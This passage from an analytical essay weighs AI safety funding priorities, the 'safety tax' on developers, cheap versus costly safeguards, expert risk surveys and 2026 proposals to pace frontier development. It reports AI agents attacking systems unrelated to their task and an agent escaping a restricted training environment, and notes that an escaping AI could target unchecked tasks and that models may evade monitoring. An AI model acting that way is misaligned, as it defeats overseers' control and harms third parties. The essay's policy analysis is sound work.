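Current spending appears in both tractability and neglectedness and cancels out when they are multiplied, so how much neglectedness matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress follows the logarithm of spending, *P*′(*x*) is proportional to 1 ÷ *x*, and tractability is the same at every level of spending. An extra dollar then achieves 100 times as much on a problem that receives $1 million as on an otherwise identical one that receives $100 million. If every dollar solves the same amount, tractability rises exactly as fast as neglectedness falls, and current spending doesn't affect what an extra dollar achieves.

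People who ask how tractable a problem is usually mean how far a given sum would go, and the answer already reflects how much others have done. A separate score for neglectedness then counts the same advantage twice. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider effective altruism movement give the criterion too much weight with little justification. Neglect can also be a bad sign, because some projects achieve nothing until they are large, and a field may be empty because capable people tried it and gave up.

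Supporters of the framework accept that good done per dollar is what matters but find it too hard to estimate directly. The three criteria break the estimate into questions that are easier to answer and compare. This defence works better for choosing a field than for choosing a project within it. *Evaluation frameworks* (Dickens, 2016) recommends estimating a project's extra impact directly and considering the strength of the evidence for that estimate.

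### How the main funders say they choose

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the small grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly, summarises the main funders' plans. Some amounts overlap because funders give to one another, and some are estimates.

| Funder | Expected grants in 2026 | Stated aims or method |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Usually finds projects through its own research |
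| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advises major donors and looks for projects itself |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | AI misuse, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced systems |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Neglected work, mainly in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Panels of part-time advisers recommend grants |
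| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Urgent gaps |

These descriptions mention subjects and gaps, but not starting with cheap projects. Founders Pledge, a smaller funder, also chose by gap when it made five grants in the first half of 2026. Some were to help regulators test advanced models, and others were to make the institutions that use the tests harder to dismantle.

Coefficient Giving has said the most about its reasoning. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it now gives more weight to importance and neglectedness than to tractability. One reason is that chances to make progress open and close unexpectedly, and the organisation has seen progress on problems it had expected to be intractable. Another is that Berger thinks causes differ more in importance and neglectedness than in tractability. But a funder who discounts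 tractability risks paying for work on a large, neglected problem that nobody can do anything about.

Coefficient Giving divides its budget between fields such as AI safety and farm animal welfare according to how much weight it gives each outlook. Berger doesn't use a single measure for this because almost any exchange rate between the two would put the whole budget into one of them. Within fields, and sometimes across them, Coefficient Giving has tried to make the last dollar do equal good everywhere, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Špačková and Straub derived the same condition for flood defences.

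The condition is much harder to apply to AI safety than to floods. Coefficient Giving says its methods for measuring cost-effectiveness are most developed for global health, where it can convert illness and income into a common unit. When recruiting founders for AI safety organisations, it warns them that their goal, avoiding a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure". Its estimates of risk reduction per unit cost here must therefore rest largely on judgement.

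### When staff time is scarcer than money

A cost-first ranking should divide each project's benefit by whatever resource the funder has least of. For Coefficient Giving, that is now staff time, which its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls the main obstacle to achieving more. Dividing by staff time instead of dollars changes which projects come first. Suppose a $100,000 grant takes 40 hours to assess and a $10 million grant takes 80. Even if the small grant does twice as much good per dollar, the large one does 25 times as much good per hour of staff time.

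Coefficient Giving has moved towards larger grants. Most of its grants over $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Faster decisions let the same staff assess more projects but leave less time to find out whether each project will work.

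Other funders have responded by having more people choose grants. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), which makes the case for Manifund's part-time grantmakers, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Part-time grantmakers know of opportunities that a foundation's staff would never see. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants.

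A funder can fund only projects that someone is ready to carry out. Luke Muehlhauser writes in Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. A national deterrence strategy could come first in every ranking and still get no money from a charity because nobody has proposed a way to bring it about.

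Coefficient Giving has therefore begun to look for projects itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the funder closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could plan new projects and recruit people to run them, although this work takes far more staff time per dollar. The 2025 letter says many of Coefficient Giving's best grants began this way. These grants far exceeded its usual funding standard, but a funder comparing existing applications would never have found them.

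### Where the grants have gone

*A genealogy of AI safety* gives the most recent breakdown of funding by type of work, based on one researcher's record of about $764 million in itemised grants up to June 2026. Field-building, which includes training researchers and supporting new organisations, received the most, at $326 million (about 43%). Interpretability received only about $1 million, although researchers publish far more on it than that sum suggests.

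These figures are a rough guide. The field-building total includes large government programmes that also pay for research. The record leaves out investments in companies and developers' spending on their own research, which are both important sources of money for interpretability, so it doesn't show that funders consider interpretability unimportant.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $28 million in technical grants from Coefficient Giving in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do and how they behave. The analyst sorted most grants by name alone, and Coefficient Giving's own total for that year is $46 million. That total rose to $157 million in 2025, after a call for proposals that listed 21 research areas. Coefficient Giving said it had favoured areas its evaluators knew well. That makes their judgements more reliable,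 but a promising area can go without money because nobody on the staff understands it.

Other funders divide their money by broader subject. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biological risks. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, financed by governments, companies and charities. It has announced the fund's first 60 grants.

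The cost of a first field-building grant can be a poor guide to what it will achieve. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose this example from hundreds of grants, so it shows that a cheap early grant can achieve a lot, but not how often that happens.

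### Expensive bets and cheap ones

Some funders deliberately back projects that will probably fail, because a few great successes are meant to make up for the rest. They call this hits-based giving. In August 2026, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund to take this approach and told donors to expect little or nothing from most of its grants. Its grants are usually below $150,000, so the projects are uncertain but inexpensive.

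Coefficient Giving makes bets of this kind on a much larger scale. In 2026 it approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies AI control, or how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Two of the projects that Gekker and colleagues label as AI control scored 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, despite ranking third and tenth for importance. The grants fund different work, but they suggest that difficulty alone doesn't deter the largest funder.

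In September 2026, Coefficient Giving began *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Manifund reports that funding ranges from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas for founders, each of which a grantmaker wants to fund. People are already working on some of these ideas, so existing work doesn't rule a project out.

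Hits-based giving suits a large fund better than a small one. If each grant has an independent 5% chance of success, a fund that makes ten has a 40% chance of at least one success, while a fund that makes 100 has a 99% chance. The Transformative AI Fund began with about $1 million, enough for ten grants of $100,000, so it could easily choose well and still have no successes.

A $160 million grant can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If a life is valued at $10 million, the grant breaks even when it lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 21 million. If the work has only a 5% chance of succeeding, success would have to lower that risk by about 1 in a million. Nobody can yet say whether the grant will achieve this, and an organisation that fails may look much like one making slow progress on a hard problem.

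## Should AI developers start with cheap safeguards?

A charity that funds AI safety work loses only the money it gives, but a developer that adopts a safeguard may also lose customers to a rival without it. The developer's safety tax includes the computing power a monitoring system uses, the sales lost when a cautious model refuses harmless requests, and the weeks testing adds before a release.

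### Why competition makes the tax bind

Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected loss and cost its developer $5 million to run. It would also slow the product down, so the developer would lose $20 million of profit to rivals that don't use it. Only $10 million of the expected loss would have fallen on the developer, and the rest on other people. The safeguard is well worth its cost for society as a whole, but the developer would spend or lose $25 million to avoid a $10 million loss, so it turns the safeguard down.

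In general, a developer that cares only about its own losses adopts a safeguard alone if

*s* × *r* > *c* + *k*,

where *r* is the risk reduction, *s* is the share of the harm that would fall on the developer, *c* is the running cost and *k* is the profit lost to less careful rivals.

A rule that bound every rival would remove *k*, and the developer would accept the safeguard because 10 is more than 5. Researchers could achieve the same result without a rule by finding a version that costs 1 to run and reduces profit by only 4. If the safeguard cost 15 to run, the developer would refuse it even if every rival had it. Governments would need to require it, subsidise it, or make the developer liable for more of the harm.

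Experts tend to think that *s* is small for AI. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) judged users and the general public the most exposed to AI risks, and put most of the responsibility for addressing those risks on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action won't be enough, because a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the burden alone while everyone benefits.

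### Lowering the price

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has argued in interviews for making safety cheaper. A developer under pressure adopts only safeguards that cost it little. A researcher can therefore change what several companies do by making a safeguard cheaper, whereas a better but much more expensive one may go unused.

For example, a cheap safeguard might remove 10% of the risk from each developer that uses it, while an expensive one removes 50%. If all developers contribute equally to the risk, and nine in ten adopt the cheap safeguard while one in ten adopts the expensive one, the cheap safeguard removes 9% of the total risk and the expensive one removes 5%. But if a law raised adoption of the expensive safeguard to nine in ten, it would remove 45%. The argument for cheap safeguards is therefore strongest for people who can't change the law.

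Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. In the formula, a safeguard that attracts good staff lowers *k* and could make it negative.

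This is a company's account of its own influence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates will praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The effect should also be weaker for costly practices, since a rival will copy one only if it costs less than losing staff.

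### Expensive safeguards for a few tasks

An expensive safeguard can be cheap overall if a developer uses it rarely. If a share *q* of an AI system's work gets a treatment that costs *m* times as much as ordinary work, total cost rises by

*q* × (*m* − 1).

| Share of work treated | Cost of treated work, compared with ordinary work | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 times | 10% |
| 1% | 100 times | 99% |
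| 1% | 10 times | 9% |
| 5% | 10 times | 45% |

Developers might give high-stakes tasks, such as developing new frontier models or changing a large company's main database, to several models that check each other's work, or to a slower model that they have chosen for its transparency and tested much more heavily. They could also arrange their processes so that few tasks are dangerous, just as most companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account. Some customers might identify their high-stakes tasks themselves. If a developer sold a much more reliable agent at 100 times the usual price, these customers would probably buy it for their most important work.

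Critics of the idea reply that developers already do something similar. They run automatic filters over every request and put fewer controls on weaker models. But most of these filters are designed to block dangerous requests, such as asking for instructions for making a bomb. They do little to prevent disastrous mistakes in legitimate work, such as maintaining a database for a nuclear weapons programme.

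The calculation is sensitive to how accurately the dangerous tasks can be identified. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would send about 1.1% of all tasks for the expensive treatment, and costs would rise by 108% instead of 10%. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the increase would be 19%. Dangerous tasks may also be longer than average. If each one uses ten times as much computing power as an ordinary task, even a perfect filter would nearly double the total cost.

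A more basic problem is that the method assumes the danger depends on the task. That is reasonable for accidents, since an error in a poem does less harm than an error in a power station. But an AI system trying to escape control could start from any task that gave it the access it needed, and would have a reason to choose one that nobody was checking carefully. A developer would therefore need at least some checks on ordinary work too to guard against such a system.

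### Dangers that cheap safeguards may not reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods do not let developers reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. They expect a system far more capable than people to pursue other goals and to overcome anyone who tried to stop it. Developers can test their safeguards only on systems too weak to take over, but those safeguards would then have to work the first time on a system that could. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, filters and monitoring barely reduce the main danger. They want governments to stop the development of such systems by international agreement.

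Many weak safeguards can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Ten safeguards that each stop half of all failures would then let through only about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a system will be capable enough to defeat all ten, the chance of failure is at least 5%, and an eleventh safeguard of the same kind would barely lower it. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect think the chance that a superhuman system could defeat every safeguard is close to 100%, while people who favour cheap safeguards think it is much lower, at least for the systems that arrive first.

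Cheap safeguards could also make the danger worse by reassuring people. In the experiments on displacement, a cheap measure reduced support for a costly one mainly when people had not been told how little the cheap one achieved. A developer can therefore limit this harm by saying which dangers its safeguards would not stop, although it has a commercial reason not to.

Supporters of cheap safeguards argue that these safeguards can produce evidence that persuades people to accept expensive ones. In a 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he came to support slowing AI development because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers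 to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

Supporters also hope that AI systems still weak enough for safeguards to contain will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks many years are needed before anyone can be confident that a superintelligent system is safe.

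There is more agreement about present systems. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, apart from their economic and social effects. Cheap safeguards are therefore worth adopting on either view, as long as they don't displace anything larger. It is harder to decide whether developers should already be funding other work too, particularly research that takes years to complete.

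### What 272 experts expected

The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some idea of how much experts think affordable measures can help. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons before revising their answers. Late in 2025, the participants rated 24 AI risks under two scenarios for the next five years. In "business as usual", organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against them.

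For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. Pragmatic measures lowered the average severity of each risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 for five of the risks. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of that chance the measures removed.

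| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI with unintended goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts thus expected affordable measures to roughly halve some of the worst risks, which is a strong argument for adopting them. But all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five had more than a 10% chance. Saeri and colleagues note that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

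The fall in average severity is a poor guide to how much harm the measures would prevent. Moving a 5% chance from catastrophic to negligible lowers the average by 0.2 points, and so does moving a 20% chance down one level in the middle of the scale. The first change could save many thousands of times as many lives, because the middle level covers at most 99 casualties and the level above it covers up to a million deaths.

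The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, but those risks aren't necessarily easier to reduce. If a measure halves every risk, a 20% risk falls by 10 percentage points and a 10% risk by only 5. The experts may also have assumed that work on the most serious risks was already under way.

Comparing shares instead of points removes the effect of the starting level, but still doesn't show which risk is easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not specify measures or a budget, because they thought a figure such as a percentage of GDP would mean little even to experts. One expert may have imagined a few new tests, and another a large government programme. If experts imagined more spending against competition than against the concentration of power, competition would show a larger fall even if it were harder to reduce. A study could compare the two properly by asking experts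 what the same sum would achieve against each risk.

The probabilities are also opinions, and they cover an unusually broad set of harms. In forecasting tournaments on much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Statistical tests showed that the experts consistently expected pragmatic measures to help, but such tests can't show whether the experts were right.

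### Laws and promises that share the cost

Experts in RAND's survey of legal measures rated mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions as the least promising, even though rules for everyone are the obvious remedy if competition makes safety unaffordable. They rated voluntary standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks as the most promising. These measures cost developers less but leave them free to do no more than their rivals.

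The two surveys are more compatible than they seem. Saeri and colleagues conclude that enforceable rules are needed, while RAND's experts doubted that Congress or federal agencies would adopt comprehensive rules within five to ten years. RAND's experts also answered in January and February 2025, before the incidents and company appeals of 2026. Amodei now wants Congress to require testing of frontier models by government agencies or licensed organisations, and to let the government block dangerous ones.

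AI developers have written rules for themselves. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a developer specifies dangerous capabilities in advance and explains how test results will affect what it builds and releases. This is close to impact-first ranking, because the severity of the harm a model could cause determines which safeguards it needs.

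Some frameworks have also let developers change their requirements in response to competitors. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, say so publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy at that time contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

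The argument that safeguards achieve little when a rival has none works for misuse. If one model will already help anyone who wants to make a weapon, criminals will use that one, and safeguards on a second model prevent little. The argument works badly for loss of control, because each system can escape separately, so a developer's safeguards still matter when a rival is careless. If two systems each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total risk from 2% to almost 4%.

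European law puts more weight on the risk itself. Under the EU's AI Act, measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose AI must be proportionate to those risks, taking account of their severity and probability. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign it agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. But the developer proposes the level, and "proportionate" is not defined by fixed numbers such as the factors of two, three and ten in the British guidance on nuclear sites. A developer that thinks a safeguard costs too much can therefore still argue that the risk was acceptable without it.

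### Paying to slow down

In late 2026, the two leading American developers offered a test of whether companies will accept a much larger safety tax. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

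As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require such a wait from every developer, starting at 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep each model from immediately speeding up the development of the next.

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. It wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, a pause the company says came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so cautious developers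 don't fall behind. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time each of Anthropic's measures would gain. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and the group assumed that the waiting periods would apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

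| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most progress doesn't stop. A developer can therefore sacrifice a lot to gain little time. But the delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, so its value depends on what Anthropic achieves in those weeks.

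Critics consider all of this far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumes that reaching dangerous capabilities might take six more generations of models, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks.

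Amodei rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. With that lead, the United States could delay by two months but not by several years, so Lifland wants it to pause now and negotiate a joint slowdown with China.

It is also unclear how much the companies are giving up. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that their earlier promises to slow down worried some of the start-ups that buy from them. But Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best way to sell AI. If slowing down also saves money, a developer's willingness to do it is weaker evidence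 of how large a safety tax it would accept.

### Limits that are cheap to evade

A shared limit removes the competitive disadvantage only if developers can't get around it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

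凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also move their effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He wants developers to track finished models' abilities as well, including how well the models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

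Limits on computing power may be harder to evade. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log how they use their chips and publish the totals. In their example, research on improving AI falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. In Gan's model, halving the research share reduces the pace of progress to about 71% of its original level. If the same relationship held for this larger cut, the pace would fall to about 55%, and two years of progress would take more than three and a half years. The delay of more than a year and a half is roughly what Amodei hopes for, and the developer would still have most of its chips for customers and safety work.

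Developers would then have a reason to relabel their research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as research on improving AI, because missing some of that research would do more harm than restricting some harmless work. Dean and Larsen think that basic logging would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

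Such audits require outsiders who can see what a company is doing. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. This costs far less than slowing down, and Anthropic could do it without waiting for its rivals. Amodei calls such access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Evaluators remove little risk by themselves, but without them no developer could trust its rivals to keep an expensive agreement, so in this case the cheap measure should come first.
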